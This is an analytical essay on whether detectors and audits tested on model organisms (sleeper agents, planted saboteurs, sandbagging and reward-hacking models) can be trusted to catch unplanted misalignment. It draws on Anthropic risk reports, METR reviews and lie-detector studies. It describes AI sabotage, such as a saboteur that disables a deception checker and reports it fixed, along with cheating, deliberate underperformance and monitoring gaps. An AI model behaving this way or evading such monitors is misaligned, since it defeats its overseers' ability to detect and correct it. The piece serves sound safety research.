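The bank's developer could look for a precedent instead of counting detections. If another developer had used tests on model organisms to resolve a doubt about hidden misbehaviour, and outside reviewers had agreed, he could copy the argument. Anthropic has published a hypothetical safety argument that relies on such tests, and reports on real models that cite such tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two of those reports.

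### An imaginary case with three organisms

In its 2024 post on possible safety cases, Anthropic imagined a developer whose model may be able to sabotage its users' work or hide its abilities during tests. The developer can't argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, so in the post's first sketch she argues that she can read enough of the model's internals to catch it doing either. Every experiment in the sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic assumed they would all go well.

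The imaginary developer uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many directions called features. Her researchers identify the features connected with deception or harmful plans and monitor them while the model is in use. If a feature of high concern becomes active, the monitor ends the session. If this happens more than a handful of times, she withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. The bank's developer is proposing much the same thing with a single direction, but unlike her, he has not decided in advance how to respond to an alarm. Anthropic notes that supervised probes could replace sparse autoencoder features in a similar case.

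She has to answer the doubt that the model might reason about something harmful without activating any of the monitored features. She does this with three organisms that she considers "representative of the most plausible forms of malign AI". In each, some monitored features were active whenever the organism defected and inactive in harmless situations. Switching those features off stopped the harmful behaviour, so they helped to cause it.

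The developer in the sketch claims that her three organisms are representative, meaning that an unplanted failure would activate the same features as they do. She states this only as her opinion and gives no evidence for it.

At another point she does argue from planted failures to unplanted ones, and cleverly. A sparse autoencoder can miss a feature that is rare in its training data, so she measures how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor and how many times the autoencoder must encounter a feature to learn it. Suppose these numbers are 250 and 50 (my figures). A random fifth of the training data would contain about 50 of the backdoor examples, so she trains the autoencoder on rather more than a fifth. She assumes that an accidental failure would need more examples than a designed backdoor, and so would be harder to miss. If that is right, planted backdoors are the harder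 test, and success on them carries over to accidental failures. The bank's developer has no comparable argument for his probe. Anthropic concedes that the real measurements might require an impractical amount of data.

The sketch also includes a game between two teams. The red team builds an organism, such as a sleeper agent, that is meant to misbehave in a particular situation without being caught by the blue team. The red team knows the blue team's procedure but not which features the blue team monitors. It may use any recipe if it can explain how training could produce such a model, for instance because someone poisoned the data. In the sketch, the blue team catches every sleeper agent. This is better evidence than three organisms chosen by the developer, because the red team is looking for recipes that defeat the detector.

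Anthropic lists several weaknesses in this evidence. Real misalignment might arise through different mechanisms from those in the organisms, which would make tests on the organisms less reassuring. Organisms are also hard to make, so the red team may produce only a few kinds. Over many rounds, the blue team could then fit its procedure to those kinds, even if nobody told it how the organisms were built.

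It is also unclear what would count as winning. Suppose the red team wins the first round, and the blue team then changes its procedure and wins the next five. Those five wins may overstate how well the new procedure works, because the blue team designed it in response to the first organism and the later ones may resemble that organism. Anthropic asks about a case like this but does not set a threshold. Referees could also interpret the rule about plausible organisms differently. A lenient referee might admit backdoors that no ordinary training would produce, while a strict one might exclude a real threat because nobody had yet thought of how it could arise.

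The imaginary developer treats her doubt as answered, but Anthropic does not, and says that none of the sketches in the post "fully succeeds" in addressing the risk of sabotage. A reader who thought that three organisms left a one-in-three chance of failure was therefore criticising a case that Anthropic itself considered incomplete.

### Supporting evidence in a report on a real model

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4, which was already in use. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the existing level of risk, not claiming to have met a level set in advance.

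One of the three main claims is that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across interactions. This claim relies heavily on a pre-release alignment audit, which used more than a dozen evaluation and testing techniques and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. An obvious doubt is that the auditors may have failed to test for some important kind of bad behaviour. Anthropic accepts that this is probably true to some extent, and claims only that the audit would have caught a broad pattern of dangerous behaviour or motivation.

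Anthropic supports this narrower claim partly with evidence from model organisms. In two earlier exercises, methods that Anthropic also used in the audit were enough to catch organisms with planted misbehaviour. Anthropic calls this "prima facie evidence" that the audit has a reasonable ability to detect such behaviour. Prima facie evidence counts until someone gives a reason to discount it, which the outside reviewer did.

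METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the planted behaviours as broad, common, easily triggered and surprising. METR did not find it remarkable that auditors caught them, especially auditors with access to the training data. It thought the exercises revealed little about whether Anthropic would catch much rarer or more sophisticated misalignment. In defeater terms, this objection undercuts the inference from these organisms to harder cases.

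METR also points out that both exercises studied a model trained on fake documents about the biases of a reward model, which is a model that scores answers during training. Repeating a success on the same recipe adds little, as the earlier arithmetic on sixty organisms showed. (The second exercise also included ten models that researchers had simply instructed to behave oddly.)

METR classed its objection as a minor issue, meaning that it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. The objection seems to have been minor because the conclusion barely depended on the organism evidence, not because METR found that evidence nearly good enough. METR agreed that the risk was low, and it cited experience with earlier models and the model's limited capabilities to explain why its doubts did not worry it more.

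METR also cited the lack of evidence from the audits as part of the reason for a more serious objection. It thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out that Opus 4 recognised the tests and behaved differently in them. METR classed this as a significant issue and "mostly" agreed with the claim about dangerous goals. It still recommended that Anthropic use model organisms, or incidents that people had identified, to measure how well its monitors work.

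METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Such a penalty could teach a model to leave that reasoning out, which would make what it does write less useful to a monitor. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, this defeater was sustained and the developer had to change the case. Tests on organisms could not have settled the question, because it was about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.

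### Catching a saboteur that does not hide

Three months later, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether the same kind of audit would catch a model that was trying to sabotage Anthropic and made no effort to hide it.

Researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, starting from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned about the company's internal work. For each one, they instructed a model to sabotage the company and recorded its responses to real internal requests. They then deleted the instruction and the model's private planning, and trained a new copy on the remaining text. Two of the three learned from a model told to be subtle, and the third from a model told to do as much damage as possible. One of the two subtle models also learned from invented documents in which Claude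 turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically.

The third saboteur was sometimes very blatant. In one test, a user asked it to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the lists of phrases the program searched for, which left the program unable to detect anything, and reported that it was fixed.

An automated agent tested the three saboteurs and two benign models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he labelled all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Tossing a coin for each model would give five correct labels one time in 32.

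The agent did much worse without Bowman, identifying only the blatant saboteur. It had nearly always flagged sabotage when summarising a single transcript, but it left those findings out of its overall report on the two subtler models. Average scores did not distinguish these two from the benign models, which were also somewhat erratic. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A developer who cites this result therefore has to keep a person in the audit to read the highest-scoring transcripts.

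The test was harder than a real audit in that all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone if compared with the ordinary production version of Sonnet 4.5. It was easier in that they also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. The agent also extracted some confessions by writing the start of a model's answer for it and by reading its private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that these techniques may work only on models made with recipes like theirs. They don't think the result depended on the techniques, since Bowman also found acts of sabotage by every saboteur.

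The three saboteurs were all caught, but with only three trials, the formula from the last section allows a failure rate on such saboteurs as high as 63%. With only two benign models, the same formula allows a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The saboteurs were also not very independent, since they shared a base model and two of them learned from the same instruction.

The researchers appropriately conclude only that the audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. They name three kinds of saboteur that would be harder to catch, all of which remain open cases: one whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, one trained to hide its aims, and one that recognises when it is being audited.

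The bank's doubt also remains open, because nobody there knows which cue to try. In the audit, the saboteurs' cue was in a sense Anthropic's own work, since they misbehaved mostly on it. The audit already scored sabotage of Anthropic, among other things, so the agent was testing in roughly the right place.

### Eighteen organisms and one model

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR received in February 2026, addresses whether the model could have hidden misaligned goals from the auditors. Anthropic claims that this is very unlikely and gives seven kinds of evidence, one of which is a set of exercises with model organisms, including the saboteurs.

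| Organisms | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| One Claude Haiku 3.5 model, trained to be subtly misaligned | Human investigators identified the problem and its cause |
| Ten Claude Sonnet 3.5 models, instructed to show odd behaviours | An automated audit identified seven |
| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models, trained with realistic variants of Anthropic's production process | An automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparison models, and a brief human review found serious deception in all four |
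| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs | A person working with an automated agent identified all three |

The auditors caught 15 of the 18 organisms. Anthropic concludes that its methods catch "at least the large majority" of the behaviours studied, at least in weaker models. These results don't establish an 83% detection rate for Opus 4.6, because the four exercises used different auditors and standards for success. In the third, for example, the automated audit only had to rank an organism below a comparison model. An auditor looking for an unplanted failure may not have such a model. The comparison models in that exercise also showed some concerning behaviour.

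The four Sonnet 4 models are probably the most informative entry in the table, because their training was closest to Anthropic's normal process. The Haiku model was the only organism that researchers had worked extensively to make hard to expose, so the evidence that tests can detect determined concealment is one success on a small and now rather old model.

Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It has not repeated all the exercises with its newest auditing tools, or on organisms built from its most capable models, which it considers the most likely to evade detection. It expects its current methods to be substantially better than those in the table, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the table. Organisms also become outdated quickly. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company's August 2026 report covered an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude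 Mythos 5, which is itself a later model than Opus 4.6.

One of the three missed organisms matters more than the overall score because it deliberately did research badly, in a passive way that could pass for ordinary weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that this miss is relevant to the risks in its report, the first of which is that a model might quietly underperform on safety research across many tasks. For that risk, Anthropic rates its monitoring as weak protection and the model's lack of inclination to sabotage as strong protection. Its evidence about the model's inclinations comes partly from the audit, so the argument depends heavily on auditing for a kind of behavior that an earlier version of the automated audit missed in an organism test. Anthropic also has other evidence about the model's inclinations, so the miss doesn't defeat the argument, but a reviewer should ask whether the improved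 audit now catches that organism.

Besides using organisms to test detectors, Anthropic treats the difficulty of making them as some evidence that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model with a coherent hidden goal by accident. Its researchers found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce such a model. Models trained to lie about a subject usually admitted it when pressed, and the Haiku model needed intensive further training before it stopped confessing.

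The inference is reasonable up to a point, because an accident does seem less likely if dozens of deliberate attempts fail. But the researchers mostly used weaker models and tried only the kinds of training that occurred to them. Also, if subtle, coherent organisms are hard to make, then auditors have had few of them to practise on, and the detection results in the table come mainly from easier cases.

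### The doubt that Anthropic left open

The Opus 4.6 report also covers the kind of doubt that the bank's reviewer is considering. Anthropic distinguishes a model that pursues a dangerous goal everywhere from one that misbehaves only in a narrow set of situations. It is fairly confident that Opus 4.6 is not the first kind, but much more cautious about ruling out the second. It expects backdoors planted through poisoned training data to be especially difficult to catch.

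Tools that read the model's internals do not change this assessment. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks they would probably have found a misaligned goal that was active in many contexts, but probably not one that, like a sleeper agent's, stayed inactive in the contexts they studied.

Anthropic therefore does not mark the doubt resolved. It assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare, undetected forms of conditional misbehaviour, and relies on safeguards and the model's limited abilities to keep the damage small. In the terms used earlier, this is a residual risk. Anthropic created the sleeper agents and the probe, yet the bank's developer is asking for a stronger status than Anthropic gave a similar doubt about its own model.

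The safeguards have gaps as well. One automatic monitor checks at least 10% of the prompts that most employees send to Anthropic's coding tool. Even if the monitor sampled prompts at random and recognised every defection it checked, the minimum rate would leave a 35% chance that ten defections all escaped it. Anthropic says it has not tested its automatic monitors end to end. It has no monitoring aimed at sabotage in outside customers' use, which would include the bank's.

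Anthropic does not claim in either of these two risk reports to have resolved a doubt on organism evidence alone. It always presents the organisms alongside other evidence, such as the model's measured abilities and experience with its predecessors. The developer can cite the reports as a precedent for including organism tests in a safety case, but not for resolving a defeater with them.

### How METR closed some of its own doubts

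METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report. It recommends its review of the first, from 11 February, because that was the report as originally received (METR, 2026). In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, METR again agrees that the overall risk is very low but not negligible. However, it records its position as "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden misaligned goals from the auditors, and it found that the combined evidence did not strongly support this claim.

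That evidence includes the organism exercises, though METR does not single them out. METR's main worry was that the model could detect that it was being tested. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the audit had not caught. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. None of this behaviour was catastrophic, but METR thought the audit might also have missed something worse. METR said it was more confident that the overall risk was low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

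METR marked a few doubts as "Issue resolved by private correspondence" when Anthropic supplied further information or reasoning that led METR to drop an objection. In one case, METR had wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning mentions its decisions to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that it generally does, and METR removed the issue. METR had also questioned an automated scan for training tasks that might reward seeking power. After learning that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those, METR lowered the issue from significant to minor but kept it on the list.

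These decisions are a better example for the bank's reviewer than any of the organism tests. In both cases, the new information was about Opus 4.6 or its training, so METR did not have to assume that some other model resembled it. The second case also shows that a reviewer can give partial credit. But an outsider can't check the reasoning behind an issue resolved in private, and the label doesn't include the conditions for reopening the issue. The bank's reviewer would want both the reasoning and those conditions in the file.

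### After Opus 4.6

Anthropic published its next assessment, the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of one safeguard test because its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. Readers of the first version could have thought the result applied to the whole system. It is the same mistake to assume that a detector works on kinds of failure it has never been tested on.

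An organism test of that model may have exposed a weakness in the audit. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that a misaligned model using fairly simple strategies could pass all of Anthropic's evaluations undetected, and writes that the model organism test confirms this. If this one commentator's reading is correct, the organism refutes any claim that the audit catches every model of its kind.

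The auditors later faced failures that nobody had planted. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5, Anthropic investigated some of the model's biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause. It also admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present.

This is direct evidence about an unplanted failure, which the organism exercises could not provide. However, it is not a controlled comparison like Wen and colleagues', and it does not give a miss rate. The auditors may have noticed milder versions of the behaviour, and the failure involved the audit as a whole, not a probe. A developer who cites Anthropic's success with organisms to support an audit now has to explain why that audit would have done better on Mythos 5.

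## Tests that could show a countermeasure works beyond its organisms

The bank's developer needs evidence that his probe would catch a hidden policy nobody planted. He could test it on organisms made by unfamiliar recipes, in a blind audit, on models that lie without special training, or on failures that arose on their own. Each of these tests is closer to the bank's real worry than the one before it, but also harder to run.

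### Organisms made by unfamiliar recipes

A test on new organisms is informative only if the developers finished the detector, including its direction, layer and alarm threshold, before seeing them. If they try several settings on the new organisms and report the best, they have fitted the detector to the test.

A little test data can easily leak into the choice of a countermeasure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes trained on simple true and false statements and tested on ten sets of deceptive answers. However, the researchers picked the best probe using 50 samples from each of three of those sets. The leak is small, but only the other seven sets show how the chosen probe does on kinds of deception that played no part in choosing it.

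The developer also has to decide what to hold out. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 organisms from the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some organisms with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They trained every organism not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. They tuned their auditing tools on 12 organisms, which covered six behaviours and both ways of planting them, but only the weaker training against confession.

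The other 44 organisms therefore test the tools on new behaviours, the stronger training, or both, but not on a new way of planting a behaviour. On document-trained organisms with the weaker training, tools that read or alter a model's internals raised an automated auditor's success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On organisms with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The tuning may not have caused the drop, since these organisms are also harder to audit. But a developer who had tested only the easier group would have concluded that the tools help.

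Organisms from different recipes should also misbehave about equally often, as Szablewski and colleagues arranged in their comparison. Otherwise, detection rates can differ for reasons unrelated to how the organisms represent defection. Suppose a detector catches a random half of all defections, and the developer counts an organism as caught if at least one alarm is correct. Over ten triggered prompts, an organism that defects nine times is caught 99.8% of the time, and one that defects twice is caught 75% of the time.

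*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a test that deliberately varies how strongly models are trained to reward hack, meaning to score well without doing the task as intended. The researchers fitted a monitor to one model trained with no examples of reward hacking and another trained only on such examples, then tried it on models whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking examples. This can show whether the monitor works on a diluted version of the behaviour, but not whether it works on a new training recipe, because all the examples came from the same collection.

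A good test also includes a crude method that ought to fail. *Telling FIBS* contains one test that meets this condition and another, on sabotage, that does not. In the sabotage test, researchers instructed AI agents to carry out a hidden side task during ordinary work. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, but a language model that read only the agents' actions reached 97.7%. Most of the sabotage was visible to a careful reader, so the probe's high score is weak evidence that it could find something a reader would miss.

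In the more demanding test, two organisms both deny having a particular hidden goal, but one of them has it and is lying. Their wording is the same, so anyone who reads only the text has to guess which one. *Telling FIBS* reports that a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, and that at a threshold chosen beforehand it caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

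A probe could pass this test by identifying the organism, without detecting lies. The researchers also compared one organism's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it lacks, which avoids this problem.

If the probe succeeded on several unfamiliar recipes, with behaviour matched and a crude method failing, that would largely remove the worry that it works on only one recipe. The reviewer would still have to consider that planted policies may share some feature that a policy arising by accident lacks.

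### Audits by people who do not know the answer

A developer who knows which behaviour was planted in an organism can tailor a method to it without meaning to. In a blind audit, one group plants the behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

The best-known example is a 2025 game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams found the objective. This shows that skilled people can find a concealed objective they know nothing about in advance. But all four teams examined the same model, so the game provides only one organism for estimating how often audits work on other models. In a later game about models that deliberately underperform, the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify them.

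Researchers can't repeat such a game with the same people once those people know the answer. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which starts afresh each time. It investigates an organism until it has written 25,000 tokens, then gives ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model checks whether any guess is right. The researchers repeated this 16 times with each set of tools on each organism.

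| What the auditor could use | Success over all organisms |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus steering the organism towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many text openings for the organism to continue | 58.0% |

The recipe used to train the organisms affected auditing success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on document-trained organisms with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on conversation-trained organisms with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which recipe best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, and that developers should validate their tools on organisms made with many recipes.

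Some tools made the auditor worse because it misused their output. Organisms steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the auditor wasted time on them. One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A probe with an excellent AUROC could likewise fail the bank if the people who receive its alarms do not know what to look for.

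AuditBench also doesn't test whether an auditor can recognise a model with no hidden behaviour, which the reviewer needs to know. Every organism in it has a planted behaviour, the auditor knows this, and nine of the auditor's ten guesses can be wrong without affecting the score. The overt-saboteur audit at Anthropic included two benign models because a real auditor has to be able to recognise them.

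An outside group could test the bank's probe by collecting activations from organisms and unaltered models, mixing them, and sending them to the developer without saying which models are organisms or how many there are. He would return a score for each prompt and a decision about each model before the group revealed the answers. This would remove the doubt that he had tailored the probe to the test cases, but it would not make the cases more natural. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrowly trained organisms may be easier to audit than models in which a problem emerged more diffusely.

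### Lies that nobody trained in

An ordinary model will sometimes lie if its situation gives it a reason to. These lies occur without special training, so a detector cannot catch them by picking up traces of such training. The bank could also run this test on its own assistant instead of on a different model, as tests on organisms always require.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, published by Apollo Research in 2025, reports an experiment of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained probes on two simple sets of texts. One set pairs instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, and the other contains short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more elaborate settings, including one where the model conceals its insider trading from its manager and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

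They set the alarm threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and reported that it then caught at least 96% of the deceptive ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share caught fell to 73.2%. An AUROC would not have shown this drop. The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to ordinary chat, so the bank would have to measure it again on its own coding prompts.

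It is harder to know which answers are lies. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. Smith and colleagues ask whether it is deceiving its manager or acting out a story it believes the user asked for. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar prompt, in which a secret service agent has to reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini lied to the President, but it also described the agent's ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist might. If a detector doesn't flag this answer, it may have missed a lie or correctly classified the answer as fiction.

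Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, so "I am Qwen" may not be a lie under that prompt.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by checking what the model says when it has no reason to lie. Cooney and colleagues built a test from trivia questions and kept only those the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question twice, once with an instruction encouraging honesty and once with an instruction encouraging lying. They acknowledge that some of the role-playing prompts may still lead the model to adopt the false belief, and they use the test mainly to compare detectors.

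The reasons for lying should vary too. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes tests on four kinds of lie, including a model's denial that it knows the user's gender and its wrong answers to questions whose correct answers could help someone build a weapon. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on a persona that contradicts established facts. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data, which affects how well each separates lying from things that merely accompany it.

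#### From prompted lies to trained ones

A countermeasure that works on prompted lies may not work even on organisms. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms that openly discuss a hidden behaviour in their private reasoning and then deny it in their answers. One believes that the user is female and chooses feminine word endings when translating into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. The private reasoning is evidence that the model holds the belief it denies. Cooney and colleagues found that this was poorly established for most of the earlier organisms they surveyed.

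Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5. Two activation probes and a classifier based on the model's answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but scored 0.65, 0.52 and 0.50 on the trained organisms. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful as part of an audit.

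*Telling FIBS*, published four months later, disputes the negative result for probes. It used 163,016 training transcripts and larger probes that read several layers and many tokens, and it reports that these probes are highly effective in the same setting. More varied data and better probes could well explain the improvement.

The choice of measure may also explain some of it. A constant shift in an organism's scores leaves the AUROC unchanged but could put every answer above the alarm threshold, which would reduce the balanced accuracy to 0.5. This cannot be the whole explanation, since one of the new probes did well at a threshold set in advance. But because the two measures can differ in this way, the bank's developer should report both.

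The dispute matters to the reviewer because both groups were testing only a small step, from one artificial kind of lie to another, and whether detectors carried over still depended on the detector. A good result on prompted lies would remove the worry that the probe responds only to traces of special training, but it would not show that the probe detects a policy the model learned by accident. In these tests, a prompt gives the model its reason to lie.

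### Failures that arose by themselves

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is still the closest to the test the reviewer wants. In it, a version of Anthropic's probe did little better than chance at detecting unintended misleading.

The misleading behaviour is well documented. The question-answering model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument. Training with a reward from a general model of human preferences raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. To check the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading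 behaviour.

The result for the probe is less certain, because the model may have believed many of its wrong answers. A better experiment would keep only wrong answers to questions that the same model answers correctly when asked neutrally. It would also include a planted twin, deliberately trained from the same base model to mislead people equally often on the same tasks. If the probe caught the twin and missed the original, that would be good evidence that planting makes the difference. The model trained on correct answers would be a useful control. If the probe separated that model's right and wrong answers equally well, it would probably be detecting uncertainty or error.

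The experiment is also two years old and used small models. The probes in *Telling FIBS* are much more capable, but nobody seems to have tried them on models like these. Until someone does, the 2024 result is a good reason to require such a test, but it can't be used to predict how a modern probe would do.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a richer test case. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real training environments where it could use them. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, including attempts to sabotage code for safety research.

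The researchers supplied the knowledge and chose the environments, so the cheating was partly planted. The wider misbehaviour was not an explicit target of the training, which makes it more useful for testing a detector. A developer in Anthropic's position could finalise a probe in advance and run it on copies of the model saved at different points in training. The early copies would show how often the probe raises false alarms, and the later ones would show whether it detects the change.

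Models already in public use provide another intermediate case. *Telling FIBS* reports that its probes also detect deception in prominent open models that lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure. Nobody created these lies to test a detector. But they cover only a few well-known subjects, and a model that has learned to avoid a subject may have little in common with one that quietly inserts vulnerabilities.

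More serious misbehaviour came to light in 2026. *Telling FIBS* refers to incidents in which AI agents escaped their isolated environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. It cites them as a reason to build better detectors, but its own sabotage tests use agents instructed to do a hidden task. Nobody seems to have published a test of a probe on those incidents yet.

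One practical reason is that a probe needs the model's activations, which outsiders cannot get for a company's private model. The company could run the probe itself if it kept the transcripts and the exact version of the model. It would also have to decide which steps to count as deceptive, and Smith and colleagues warn that real cases are often harder to label than constructed ones because there are more possible explanations for what the model did. They still think real cases are worth studying because they are much harder to fake. For a monitor meant to prevent harm, it may be enough to label the harmful action without determining the model's intention.

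### What software engineers measured

Software engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. They want to know how well a set of tests catches bugs, but nobody knows all the bugs in a program. They therefore make many copies of the program, put a small artificial fault into each, and count how many of these copies, called mutants, the tests catch. A typical fault replaces "less than" with "greater than" or deletes a line.

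Mutation testing is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) measured whether they do in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They began with 1,179 changes that developers of five large Java programs had marked as bug fixes. They discarded cases that would not compile, bugs they could not reproduce, and fixes they could not separate from other changes, which left 357 real bugs. For each bug, they had two versions of the program that differed only by the fix.

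When a developer discovers a bug, she usually adds a test that catches it. Just and colleagues found that for 73% of the bugs they studied, the improved set of tests also caught more mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate changes, than the old set did. They thought better rules for making mutants would help with another 32 bugs. The remaining 63, about 17%, had no obvious counterpart among mutants. Most came from a wrong algorithm, which no small change to a correct program would imitate.

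They then compared thousands of automatically generated sets of tests. Tests that run more of the program will catch more faults of every kind, which would confound the comparison, so they counted only mutants in code that both sets of tests had run. For 182 of 194 real bugs, the sets that caught the bug caught significantly more mutants than the sets that missed it.

Results on artificial faults do track results on real ones, but how closely depends on how people make the artificial faults. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. If model organisms were also harder to detect than real cases, tests on them would understate how well a detector works. Just and colleagues also describe a later study that used a different tool to make mutants of the same program and found only a weak correlation. Engineers could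 not have predicted these results from how realistic the mutants looked.

### The same study for AI detectors

A similar study of AI detectors would start with a collection of unplanted failures. For each one, researchers would need the model or its stored activations, the prompts and outputs, and a comparison model without the failure, perhaps a copy saved before the training that caused it. They would then use different recipes to build several organisms that show the same behaviour about as often. Finally, they would run many detectors, all fixed in advance, on the organisms and the original failures.

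The tests would also have to hold the false-alarm rate constant. A detector that raises more alarms catches more failures, both planted and unplanted, just as a test suite that runs more code catches more mutants and more bugs.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Detector | Organisms caught | Unplanted failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% |
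| B | 95% | 52% |
| C | 90% | 45% |
| D | 80% | 30% |

The two columns rank the detectors in the same order, so a developer who had only the organism results would correctly choose detector A. But it would be wrong to tell the reviewer that detector A misses 1% of hidden policies, because it misses 40% of the failures that arose on their own. Similarly, Just and colleagues recommend using mutants to compare sets of tests, but do not treat the percentage of mutants caught as the percentage of bugs caught.

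If the relationship held across many detectors and failures, researchers could estimate the second column from the first, with a margin of error. The bank's developer could then correct his 99.3%. He would also learn which recipes predict best and which unplanted failures have no counterpart among organisms.

Building such a collection would take a lot of work. Just and colleagues kept about 30% of their candidates. At that rate, getting the 59 failures needed for an upper bound of 5% would take about 195 candidates, more than one research group is likely to find. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) describes a shared database of real bugs, built because such bugs are hard to extract and reproduce and researchers were falling back on artificial ones. AI companies could contribute to something similar without releasing their models, by running other people's detectors on their own recorded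 failures and publishing the scores.

### The failures that somebody noticed

Even a large collection would contain only failures that somebody had found. Just and colleagues faced the same problem, because developers do not record every bug. They argued that it probably did little harm, since earlier work had found no relationship between the type of a bug and whether developers had linked it to its fix. They also had a large sample. The same argument is less likely to hold for AI failures, because whatever makes a failure easy for people to notice may also make it easy for a detector to catch.

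Suppose that 100 models have an unplanted failure, half of them blatant and half subtle. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Failures | Noticed by people | Caught by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 50 | 40 | 90% |
| Subtle | 50 | 5 | 30% |

The detector catches about 83% of the 45 known failures, but only 60% of all 100. Collecting more failures in the same way would make the 83% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 60%.

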